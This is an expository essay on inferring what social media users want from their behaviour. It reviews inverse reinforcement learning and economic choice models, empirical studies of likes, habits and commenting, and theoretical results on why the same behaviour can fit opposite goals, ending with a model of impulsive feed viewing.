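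| Baseline, evening/morning | Inferred costs | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | Mornings cost 1.39 more | Evenings |
| 80/20 | Equal | None |
| 90/10 | Evenings cost 0.81 more | Mornings |

The 50/50 baseline might suit a freelancer who is equally free at both times but saves posting for the evening. The 80/20 baseline might suit someone who posts whenever they have a spare moment, which is mostly after work. Someone with a 90/10 baseline has even less time in the morning but makes an effort to post before leaving the house.

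All three combinations of baseline and costs predict that 80 per cent of future posts will come in the evening, so we can't tell from the posting record alone which is right. More data from the same working weeks wouldn't help. The size of the costs is also uncertain, because only c divided by γ affects behaviour. Doubling γ changes the 1.39 to 2.77 without changing any prediction.

A change in the person's circumstances could distinguish between the explanations. Suppose they go on holiday and are equally free in the morning and the evening, so the baseline becomes 50/50. If mornings really cost 1.39 more, they will still post in the evening 80 per cent of the time. If the costs are equal, the evening share will fall to 50 per cent, and if evenings cost 0.81 more, it will fall to 31 per cent.

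Economists often estimate preferences to predict what people will do under conditions they haven't yet faced. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had varied so little that researchers couldn't tell directly from past data what a cut would do. They estimated what Danish car owners wanted and simulated their choices under other tax rates. A platform that plans to remove autoplay faces a similar problem.

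Rawat and Rust describe the basic difficulty, that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as one that economists and machine-learning researchers share. (It isn't limited to baselines, since a person's mistakes and biases create the same ambiguity.)

### Why people don't always pick the cheapest option

An analyst who treats every sequence of actions as equally likely, to avoid choosing a baseline, has still chosen a uniform one. Wang and colleagues show that this choice gives maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method in the field. They fairly object that online users' ordinary behaviour is far from uniform. In the example, the uniform baseline leads to the conclusion that the person prefers evenings.

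Researchers also disagree about what the formula means. With two options and a 50/50 baseline, it is the "softmax" or logit rule, in which lower-cost options are more likely but none is certain. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually derive this rule by assuming people always pick their best option, but for reasons the analyst only partly sees. On this account, our evening poster posts in the morning on days when something happens at breakfast that they want to talk about.

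In inverse reinforcement learning, the same rule comes from adding a reward for unpredictability, as if the person liked to vary what they do. Rawat and Rust don't see why people would care about this for its own sake. They also describe a derivation by Matejka and McKay in which people don't know which option is best and finding out takes effort, so some of their choices are mistakes.

The morning posts could therefore reflect the effort of changing a routine, a good reason, a taste for variety or a mistake. The formula fits equally well whether the person posts in the morning by mistake or for a good reason. An app that prompts them to post in the evening instead would help if the morning posts were mistakes, but it would get in the way if the person had a good reason for them.

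### Likes and the delay between posts

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, took a more restrictive approach by choosing the form of the cost function in advance. They adapted a theory about animals pressing levers for food. A rat that gets more food per minute loses more by resting, so it should press faster. They modelled posts as lever presses and likes as food.

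The net reward from a post is

R − C/τ − R̄ × τ,

where R is the number of likes, τ is the time since the previous post, C is how much effort posting takes, and R̄ is the average net reward that the person has come to expect. The term C/τ makes it more costly to post three times in one day than three times in three days. The term R̄τ is the reward the person forgoes by waiting.

For a given R̄, the total of these two costs is lowest when they are equal, at a delay of √(C/R̄). With C = 4, R̄ = 1 and time in days, the best delay is two days, which gives a total of 2 + 2 = 4. The total is 5 for a delay of either one day (4 + 1) or four days (1 + 4).

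Two days is also best for someone with C = 16 and R̄ = 4. A person who finds posting easy and expects little reward can post as often as one who finds it hard and expects a lot. Someone who doesn't care about likes can also post at that rate, for example by sharing photos of their garden every other day to keep a record of it.

Variation in likes helps tell these people apart. If R̄ rises from 1 to 4 for the person with C = 4, their best delay falls from two days to one, while the gardener's delay stays the same. But doubling both the effort of posting and the value of every like leaves the best delay unchanged, so the delays can show that someone trades effort against likes, but not how much either matters to them.

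People in the full model learn the best delay by trial and error rather than calculating it. They adjust the time to the next post depending on whether waiting longer or shorter than last time was worthwhile. The researchers fitted three numbers to each user: the learning rate, the effort of posting and the initial delay.

The analysis covered over a million posts by 4,168 people. About half were Instagram users who had entered a photography contest in 2014, and the rest posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, the learning model explained the delays between posts better than a model with a constant average delay. Instagram users' delays were about 18 per cent (roughly eight hours) shorter when their estimated reward rate was high for them than when it was low. On the three forums, delays were 8, 16 and 18 per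 cent shorter.

A more precise comparison also gives the theory some support. Under the square-root formula, a 1 per cent rise in the reward rate should shorten the best delay by about 0.5 per cent. Lindström and colleagues found decreases of 0.34 per cent on Instagram and between 0.18 and 0.41 per cent on the forums. These effects are in the right direction but smaller, as one would expect if people adjust slowly or also post for other reasons.

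On a real platform, likes and posting could rise together for some other reason, such as a holiday that gives people both better photos and more time. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received a random number of likes, supposedly from other users, between 0 and 9 in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts when they received fewer likes. Since the researchers set the likes themselves, this is good evidence that likes affect how soon people post again, at least during a short session with strangers.

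It is weaker evidence about what people want from posting. Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that people also post to express themselves and build relationships, and that their findings don't rule out important roles for such motives. They add that their data don't speak directly to whether heavy use is harmful or addictive. They do suggest that a platform could use the estimates to design personal interventions, for example by making posting more effortful for people with a low C. That would depend on C measuring effort and not some other reason for posting quickly, such as having a lot to say. (Other researchers read the time before a user returns as a sign of lasting value, a different inference from the same sort of record.)

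### Reward or habit

A person may also keep posting at the same pace because they have done so for months. The constant-delay model that Lindström and colleagues used for comparison didn't allow for a pace that drifts over time and then persists. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) added this possibility in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*. In their model, habit keeps the next delay close to the average of recent ones however many likes the user gets, while reward learning shortens the delay when likes are plentiful. A weight for each user sets how much the habit counts.

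Researchers compared seven models on posts by 2,696 Twitter users. They first explored data from 1,138 users, registered their analysis plan, and then repeated the analysis on the other 1,558. Models that combined reward learning with habit fitted best in both groups, and in the second group they also fitted better than the 2021 model.

Turner and colleagues then checked whether reward learning was needed. Someone who learns from rewards should tend to post again sooner after a post that gets more likes than their recent ones. The real users showed this tendency, but simulated users without reward learning did not. The real users' response was nearly three times as strong as that of users simulated with the best combined model, though weaker than that of simulated users who learned only from rewards. The combined model therefore seems to underestimate how much likes matter.

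People who posted more often had a higher habit weight and a steadier pace. Younger people and women relied slightly more on reward learning, while older people and men relied slightly more on habit.

The distinction matters because habits can persist even when they conflict with a person's explicit goals, as Turner and colleagues explain. But their habit term measures only how closely a person's pace resembles their recent pace, so someone who has a regular work schedule or likes to post once a day would also look habitual.

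The users had also filled in a questionnaire about their happiness. Turner and colleagues found curved relationships between happiness and two of the model's measures in the first group, but not in the second. Neither the habit weight nor the learning rates were reliably linked to wellbeing. So an analyst could have learned little about users' happiness from how much their posting depended on likes or habit. The questionnaire didn't ask what users hoped to get out of Twitter.

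### Adolescents and adults

Parents and policymakers often worry that teenagers are especially sensitive to likes. To test whether they are, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, applied the 2021 model to 1.7 million Instagram posts by 7,718 users with estimated ages of 13 to 19 and 8,895 with estimated ages of 30 to 39. They inferred how quickly each user adjusted their posting in response to likes and how much effort posting took.

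The adolescents' average learning rate was 44 per cent higher than the adults', while their effort cost was about the same. But learning rates varied so much within each age group that the standardised difference was just 0.08. If the rates followed bell curves, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult only about 52 per cent of the time.

The estimates for individuals are also unreliable. Before analysing the real data, da Silva Pinho and colleagues simulated users with known learning rates and effort costs, then tried to recover those values from the simulated posts. The correlation between true and recovered values was only 0.18 for learning rate and 0.36 for effort cost. The method did recover the difference between two large simulated groups, so the comparison of averages is more trustworthy than any individual estimate. A platform shouldn't use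 the model to decide which teenagers are sensitive to likes.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which they asked people how they felt. For 14 minutes, 92 adolescents and 102 adults could scroll through memes and post their own choices from a set. Posts received many likes in the first half and few in the second. On a scale from 1 to 100, the adolescents' mood fell by about 6 points when likes became scarce, compared with about 3 for the adults. (Everyone had the plentiful half first, so boredom may have contributed, especially if adolescents bored more quickly.)

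The participants' posting delays didn't differ between the two halves. An observer with only the timestamps would have seen no reaction to the loss of likes, although the participants said they felt worse.

### Comments on YouTube

Some researchers infer the goals of groups rather than individuals. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) treats everyone who interacted with one category of videos, such as gaming or news, as a single agent. The data cover about 140,000 videos and more than 9 million users from 2007 to 2015.

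The model classifies each video by whether it had more than 10,000 views after a day. The group's action, measured a day later, is one of six combinations of comment count (few or many) and balance of likes and dislikes (negative, neutral or positive). The group doesn't see the video's popularity perfectly, and paying closer attention takes effort. Economists call this rational inattention, meaning that people choose how much to find out by weighing the value of better information against the effort of getting it.

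Hoiles and colleagues test whether any utility function is consistent with this account, much as the generalised axiom tests purchases. If one is, no other action would have offered a group higher expected utility, given what its actions suggest it knew. The groups also couldn't have raised their total expected utility by exchanging their ways of paying attention.

Ten of the 18 categories passed, and they contained 90 per cent of the videos. The other eight came close. When Hoiles and colleagues dropped the condition on attention costs, all 18 passed, so the weaker test couldn't distinguish between categories. When they required attention costs to follow a standard formula from information theory, only two passed exactly. Most of the support therefore comes from a version of the model that assumes little about the cost of attention.

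They also report that the inferred utilities predict commenting behaviour with 83 per cent accuracy. Of the 18 predictions they list, 15 are right about whether there will be many or few comments. But a rule that popular videos get many comments and unpopular ones get few would be right in 16 of those cases. Five predictions gave the exact outcome out of six possible ones.

Hoiles and colleagues conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos. But a video with more viewers has more people who might comment, so a high total doesn't show that any one viewer is keener to do so. Their own curve relating comments to views suggests that viewers are less keen to comment on popular videos. It gives about 76 comments at 10,000 views and 578 at 100,000, or 7.6 and 5.8 per thousand views. All the data came from YouTube's records, and nobody asked viewers why they commented.

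### Disagreement on Reddit

In *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu (2025) asked whether people who frequent the same Reddit communities also behave alike. They studied 662 users and 5.9 million interactions, and used a language model to sort replies into agreement, disagreement and neutral comments. For each user, they used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function and, from that, a policy. The policy is a table of the user's chance of taking each action in each situation, such as replying with disagreement after someone disagrees with them.

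They then grouped users with similar policies and found five types. Some mostly started discussions, for example, and others mainly commented on the original post. They called 124 users, or 19 per cent, "Disagreers". These users often posted disagreeing replies, particularly after receiving one, and seldom waited for an answer. Comparing policies also revealed similarities that comparing topics would not, such as between users of the football and League of Legends communities.

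Yuan and colleagues go further than this. They write that the purpose of the Disagreers "seems to be to disagree with others", and that their analysis uncovered users' "intrinsic drivers". But they grouped users by their policies, which describe what people do, rather than by the estimated rewards. The maximum entropy method also starts from a uniform baseline, so a user who constantly meets claims they think are false can look like one who enjoys arguing.

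The setting seems to matter. Disagreers were common in general news and politics communities, but only 5 of 45 users from a pro-Trump community were among them. When the researchers read a sample of that community's comments, they found that the users agreed with each other and aimed most of their plentiful abuse at people outside the discussion. Some of them might well have counted as Disagreers in a community full of opponents. Yuan and colleagues didn't survey any users, so they couldn't check whether the Disagreers liked to argue, wanted to correct mistakes or felt they had to defend themselves.

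## Why the same behaviour fits opposite goals

Even if one of those Reddit users were perfectly rational, with no habits, slips or false beliefs, a researcher who could watch them for ever couldn't work out exactly what they wanted, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, any behaviour is optimal if the reward for everything is zero, just as a shopper who is indifferent between everything can buy any basket without contradicting their preferences.

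According to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged the problem in 2000, in the paper that first formalised inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust describe Ng and Russell's remedy, which was to choose the reward function under which the person's behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. This produces a single answer, but only by assuming that the person's choices were clearly better than the alternatives, which they may not have been.

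### Rewards that cancel out

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which reward functions an observer cannot tell apart. If a person follows the logit rule, choosing better options more often but not always, two kinds of change to the rewards leave the behaviour the same.

One way to change the goal in a model without changing the behaviour it predicts is to add rewards that cancel out over time. Suppose a viewer gives a reward one step from now 0.9 times the weight of a reward now. We can take any reward function that explains their behaviour, add 9 for opening the video app, subtract 10 for closing it, and subtract 1 for each extra step they stay in between. If they close the app one step after opening it, the changes add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If they stay for one extra step,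 the total is 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0, and it is still 0 however long they stay. The new function describes someone who loves opening the app and hates closing it, but it predicts the same behaviour.

The other way is to move reward between outcomes that the person can't control. Suppose pressing play brings up a funny clip half the time and a dull one half the time, with no way to skip. One viewer gets 4 from a funny clip and 0 from a dull one, while another gets 0 from a funny clip and 4 from a dull one. Both expect 2 from pressing play, so if going to bed is worth 1 to each of them, they press play equally often. If the app then changes so that 90 per cent of its clips are funny, pressing play is worth 3.6 to the first viewer and 0.4 to the second. The first will now tend to press play and the second will tend to go to bed.

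Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the environment changes enough, behaviour in the old one may be consistent with almost any rewards in the new one. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on what happens after an action, as they do here. Skalse and Abate add that the ambiguity does no harm if a system uses the rewards only in the environment where it learned them. So either function works while an app keeps its current design, but planning a redesign requires knowing which one is right.

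Rawat and Rust cite a proof that data on behaviour in sufficiently different environments can guarantee that the inferred rewards carry over to new environments, even if the data don't identify those rewards completely. Researchers often settle the remaining ambiguity by convention. The 2025 paper *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* gives the example of fixing the reward of an outside option at zero, as the Netflix model did for watching nothing on Netflix, though this doesn't show that subscribers get no value from doing something else.

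A person who never makes mistakes reveals even less. If our viewer always chose clips over the documentary, we could tell that they preferred clips but not by how much. Under the logit rule, choices split almost evenly when a preference is weak and become more lopsided as it gets stronger, so the frequencies indicate its strength. For this reason, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes people who always pick the best option.

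### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

All these results assume that the planner is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without knowing it. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and different pairs of p and R can produce the same behaviour, just as 3 and 4 multiply to 12 and so do −3 and −4.

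Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation and how the world would respond, so watching for longer can't help. Even then, several pairs of a goal and a way of choosing actions fit a viewer who always takes the next clip.

| Pair | What the viewer wants | How the planner works |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Clips | Picks the best option |
| Anti-rational | To avoid clips | Picks the worst option |
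| Indifferent | Nothing | Takes the next clip whatever the goal |
| Greedy | To do exactly what they do at each moment | Picks whatever pays most right now |

The anti-rational pair reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner pick the worst option instead of the best, so the two reversals cancel and leave the behaviour unchanged. In the example of evening and morning posts, a holiday could show which baseline was right, but it can't separate the rational viewer from the anti-rational one, because the anti-rational viewer gets everything backwards on holiday too.

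Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. They call the theorem a no-free-lunch result, meaning that no learning method can succeed without assumptions. They also compare it to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

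The formal setting has a finite set of actions, a person who always does the same thing in the same situation, and rewards between −1 and 1. These restrictions are mostly for convenience. The important assumption is that the planner can be any function from rewards to behaviour.

If the observer wants to help the person, this ignorance can lead to much worse outcomes. Regret, in this literature, is how much worse an outcome is than the best available one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any strategy the helper adopts, there is some reward function that makes the regret at least half the largest possible. Suppose either the clip or the documentary is worth 1 to the viewer and the other is worth −1, and the helper doesn't know which is which. Picking the wrong one causes a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1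 in either case, and no strategy can guarantee less.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann test whether a preference for simpler explanations would rule out the anti-rational viewer, which may seem contrived. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a pair fits the behaviour, running its planner on its reward reproduces that behaviour. Adding one short instruction to a program for the pair therefore gives a program for the behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The indifferent pair is little more than the behaviour written out with a reward of zero, and the greedy pair is the behaviour plus a reward of 1 for doing it. Both are about as simple as a fitting pair can be, so an observer who looks for the simplest explanation may conclude that the viewer wants nothing,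 or wants to do exactly what they do.

The anti-rational pair, meanwhile, differs from the rational one by two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't reliably separate a goal from its opposite.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the true pair is the character "0", making that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing both signs, add at most a small constant to a program's length. They leave it to intuition how small the constant has to be. This gap matters because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a pair's probability for every extra bit. With a constant of ten bits, one pair could be about a thousand times as probable as its opposite, though nothing in the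 argument suggests that the true pair would be the more probable one.

They also conjecture, with informal arguments but no proof, that the true pair is more complex than the indifferent and greedy ones. A realistic account of a person must include how strongly each bias affects them in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer would need a lot of extra information to tell how much bias contributed to each purchase. The conclusion about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture, so it holds even if the true pair is quite simple.

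Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. An appendix to the paper extends the result to measures that count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring a simple reward favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and requiring a simple planner favours the greedy pair.

### A 73 per cent click rate

The logit rule makes the problem of opposite goals easy to see in numbers. Suppose an app offers our viewer a clip and a documentary side by side many times, and they click the clip 73 per cent of the time. Under the rule,

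chance of clicking the clip = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)),

where d is the utility of the clip minus that of the documentary, and β is how closely the viewer's choices follow their utility. When β is zero they click at random, when it is large they almost always pick the better option, and when it is negative they usually pick the worse one. A click rate of 73 per cent means that β × d = ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 1.

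| β | d | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The viewer prefers the clip |
| 0.5 | 2 | They prefer it twice as strongly but choose less reliably |
| −1 | −1 | They prefer the documentary and usually pick the wrong one |

More clicks would make the 73 per cent more precise, but they wouldn't reveal β.

If β is positive, a wrong guess about its size does limited damage. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the ranking of all possible courses of action is the same whatever positive value the analyst assumes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that this happens because a person twice as consistent as the analyst thinks looks just like one whose rewards are all twice as large.

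This guarantee holds only if β is the same across all of a person's choices. Suppose the viewer picks the news over a podcast 73 per cent of the time at breakfast, when they are alert and β is 2, and the clip over the documentary 73 per cent of the time at night, when β is 0.5. The true differences in utility are 0.5 and 2. An analyst who assumes that β is always 1 gets a difference of 1 for both, and so misses that the choice at night matters four times as much. Comparing two people who differ in consistency leads to the same error.

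A negative β is unlikely to describe everything a person does, because someone who behaved that way in everything would soon come to harm. It is more plausible for some kinds of choice. For example, if misleading thumbnails make the least enjoyable clips look the best, viewers will click on those clips most often.

### When the planner is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers limit the possible planners by assuming that people are roughly rational. They hope that a roughly correct planner will lead to roughly correct rewards. Skalse and Abate have examined how far that hope is justified.

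A 2022 paper shows that a model in which people always choose the best option is unreliable if people depart from that assumption at all. The logit model still leads to the right advice about what is best for a person, provided that in every situation the person takes the best action, counting later consequences, more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. A viewer who usually picks the clip when the documentary would do them more good in the long run breaks this condition.

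Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that any mistake about how much a person discounts the future, however small, can lead an analyst to infer a reward function almost unrelated to the person's own. On their scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank every course of action the same way, the error can be about 0.5. In 2022, they had presumed that a slight mistake about the discount would still produce a similar ranking of options.

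With a discount factor of 0.9, an added reward of 9 for opening the app and a penalty of 10 for closing it one step later cancel. With a factor of 0.91, they add up to 9 − 0.91 × 10 = −0.1, a small loss per visit. Multiplying all the added rewards by 1,000 still leaves them cancelling at 0.9, but raises the loss at 0.91 to 100 per visit, which could outweigh any pleasure the app gives. An analyst who assumes 0.9 when the true factor is 0.91 could therefore settle on a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly but implies that the viewer should never open the app. Estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely, so an error of 0.01 would be a good result. Skalse and Abate prove a similar theorem for mistakes about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

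Small errors about the behaviour itself can also be serious. With β at 1, a viewer who clicks the clip 50.25 per cent of the time prefers it by 0.01, and one who clicks it 49.75 per cent of the time prefers the documentary by 0.01, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the preference. The reversed preference could be a strong one, because a near-even split can also come from a strong preference and a very low β, as when someone chooses half asleep.

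These are all worst cases, so they show that there is no guarantee against large errors, but not how often such errors occur. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an analyst may avoid some of these cases by ruling out certain reward functions in advance, such as one with enormous rewards for opening an app. This works only if the analyst doesn't rule out the true reward function.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too construct a bad case, for tasks in which actions vary continuously, such as steering. In it, a person behaves almost exactly as the analyst assumes, but the analyst infers badly wrong rewards from the recorded actions. The person's biases fall on exactly the actions that the analyst happened to record, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

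They then prove that, under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the real behaviour from the assumed behaviour.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Wang and colleagues used to measure the effort of changing behaviour. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so a reward of 1 might typically be estimated as 0.8 or 1.2.

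The proof requires that only one reward function fits the data best, and that the real and assumed behaviour are both "strongly log-concave" in the rewards, with c measuring the strength of this condition. Roughly, if making something more valuable has caused a person to choose an action less, increasing its value further can't cause them to choose that action more. For example, raising the value of chocolate never makes a chocolate lover switch to vanilla. Many ordinary biases seem to satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails. Their bound also holds only on average across possible datasets, so the error from an unlucky sample can exceed it.

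The bound can be too loose to be reassuring. Suppose people's discount factor is 0.8 but the analyst assumes 0.9, with five possible actions and rewards of at most 1. The formula for this bias then guarantees only that the divergence is at most 50. For comparison, the divergence between clicking 50 per cent and 73 per cent of the time is about 0.12.

The results were more encouraging in experiments with simulated grid mazes and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Errors in the inferred rewards shrank as the assumed planner approached the real one. In one test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to account poorly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers first inferred the players' goal using a model that assumed nearly perfect play. As they mixed more of the players' actual behaviour into that model,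 the inferred goal became steadily more accurate.

However, the only unknown in the game was the position of the landing pad, so the method never had to distinguish players trying to land from players trying to crash. Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely fit only one reward function. The two sets of results don't conflict, because Skalse and Abate's worst cases arise from ambiguity that Hong and colleagues assume is absent. A better model of the person should improve estimates of their goal when few goals are possible and they predict different behaviour, but this is much less certain when many goals fit the same behaviour.

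### Building in known biases

One way to improve the planner is to include biases that psychologists have already documented. Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming a person was noisily rational harmed inferences about what they wanted far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted simulated person walked to a nearby reward because they couldn't see a larger one further away. An analyst who assumed the person could see both would conclude that the distant reward was not much better.

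Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is weighted by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person prefers the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

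In the main example used by Evans and colleagues, a person walks through a small town with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. A walker who heads for the cafe but stops at a donut shop on the way may have preferred the cafe and failed to foresee the temptation. One who takes a longer route to the cafe may be avoiding the donuts, or may want the noodle shop on that route and not know that it is closed. Evans and colleagues gave their model three trips by the same walker, who ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. A model that doesn't allow for changes of mind infers a preference for donuts, but their model gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the cafe.

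That is not much better than even, and it depends on what the analyst assumes beforehand. When Evans and colleagues made random errors less likely in advance, the probability rose. They also asked 120 people to rate explanations of the walks, and the highest ratings went to giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Those participants had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the cafe, so they had more to go on than a single walk. Their agreement with the model shows that it matches how people interpret each other, which could still be wrong. (Whether stopping for donuts was a mistake at all is a separate question.)

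This approach assumes that the person's real bias is on the analyst's list and that the analyst has given each bias sensible odds. An anti-rational planner isn't on the list, so the model assigns it no probability.

### Learning biases from data

No list of biases is complete, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn how people plan instead of assuming particular biases. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An analyst who doesn't know that people underestimate how long work takes might conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and finish late.

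Shah and colleagues represented the planner with a neural network and assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a person could be anti-rational in all of them. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the analyst already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Either assumption rules out the opposite goal before the analyst looks at the remaining data.

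Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned only approximately, and the resulting errors were much larger than the gain. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to combine learning with what they know about human biases.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks in which the rewards are known or someone can label them. This relies on those tasks being similar to the ones the analyst wants to study. In a laboratory, a researcher can set the goal, for example by paying people to find the time of a train. A platform would usually have to ask its users what they wanted, so its inferences from behaviour would rest on stated preferences.

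Most of these methods also treat people's behaviour as fixed, although people get better at things. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the goal of someone who is still learning, under weaker assumptions than noisy rationality. It still has to assume, roughly, that practice brings behaviour closer to the goal, which rules out an anti-rational learner whose behaviour moves further from their goal.

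### Shared judgements and other evidence

People infer each other's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they make. They call these "normative assumptions" because observing behaviour can't establish them. Designers could give a machine the same assumptions, but they would have to decide whose to use. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, some people who heard an argument changed their minds about which choice was rational.

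They also use a poker game between Alice and Bob to consider looking inside the person. Alice has a full house, and only one of Bob's possible hands would beat it, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win a large pot, and believe, based on his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These goals are opposites, but calling is rational in both cases given what she believes.

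If Alice were a computer program, an analyst could read her code to check whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only if the analyst knew what the parts of the code represented. With a human Alice, the analyst would need to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

It is easier to ask a person what she wants, and answers can also be more informative than ordinary choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare short sequences of events often enough, and their answers follow the logit rule with a known β, the answers determine the reward for everything that can happen. But answering a question is also behaviour, produced by a planner that turns what a person wants into what they say. Someone who wants clips but always reports the opposite gives the same answers as an honest person who wants documentaries. Anyone who relies on the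 answers has to assume that people know what they want and are willing to say so.

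## When impulse keeps people watching

An observer can rule out the odder planners, such as the anti-rational one, by assuming that people fail to act on their goals in a particular way. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people fail because of impulse. In their example, a party host refills a bowl of chips and the guest empties it again. This seems to confirm that the guest wanted more, but the guest goes home feeling that they ate too many.

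The model, presented in 2022 and published in *Management Science* in 2024, assumes a well-meaning platform. Its managers want users to be happy but see only how long they stay, so removing the profit motive wouldn't solve the problem. A browser plug-in that reordered someone's feed for their own benefit would have the same problem, because it would rely on the same behavioural data.

### A user with two selves

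In the model, a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self watches a feed one item at a time, and four numbers describe each session.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested |
| W | Value of spending the same time on something else |
| q | Chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested |
| p | Chance that an item appeals to impulse, so that the user goes straight on to the next |

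Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness" and q its "span". In their model, impulse acts first. If an item appeals to impulse, the user starts the next one before considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the user decides reflectively and leaves once they have lost interest.

A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts as long as the reflective self is interested. The user always watches one item, then a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1−q). Each item gives the user v and takes up time worth W. Impulse makes no difference in this part, because the user would have stayed anyway.

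In the second part, the reflective self has had enough but impulse may carry on. The user watches one extra item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1−p). These items bring the reflective self nothing and still cost W each. Adding the two parts gives

expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and takes both parts into account. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

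### Equal sessions, unequal benefit

Suppose that clips are worth 2 each to our viewer, and the time a clip takes is worth 1.

| p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| 10/11 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 13/14 | 14 | 14 |

The first three rows show a platform choosing more and more moreish clips. Sessions double in length while the viewer's utility falls to zero. At p = 10/11 the viewer gains no more from the app than from never opening it, and at any higher p they quit. The platform's engineers would see engagement climb steadily and then vanish. Kleinberg and colleagues compare quitting in this way to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. They prove that if a platform can change only p, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves the viewer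 with zero utility.

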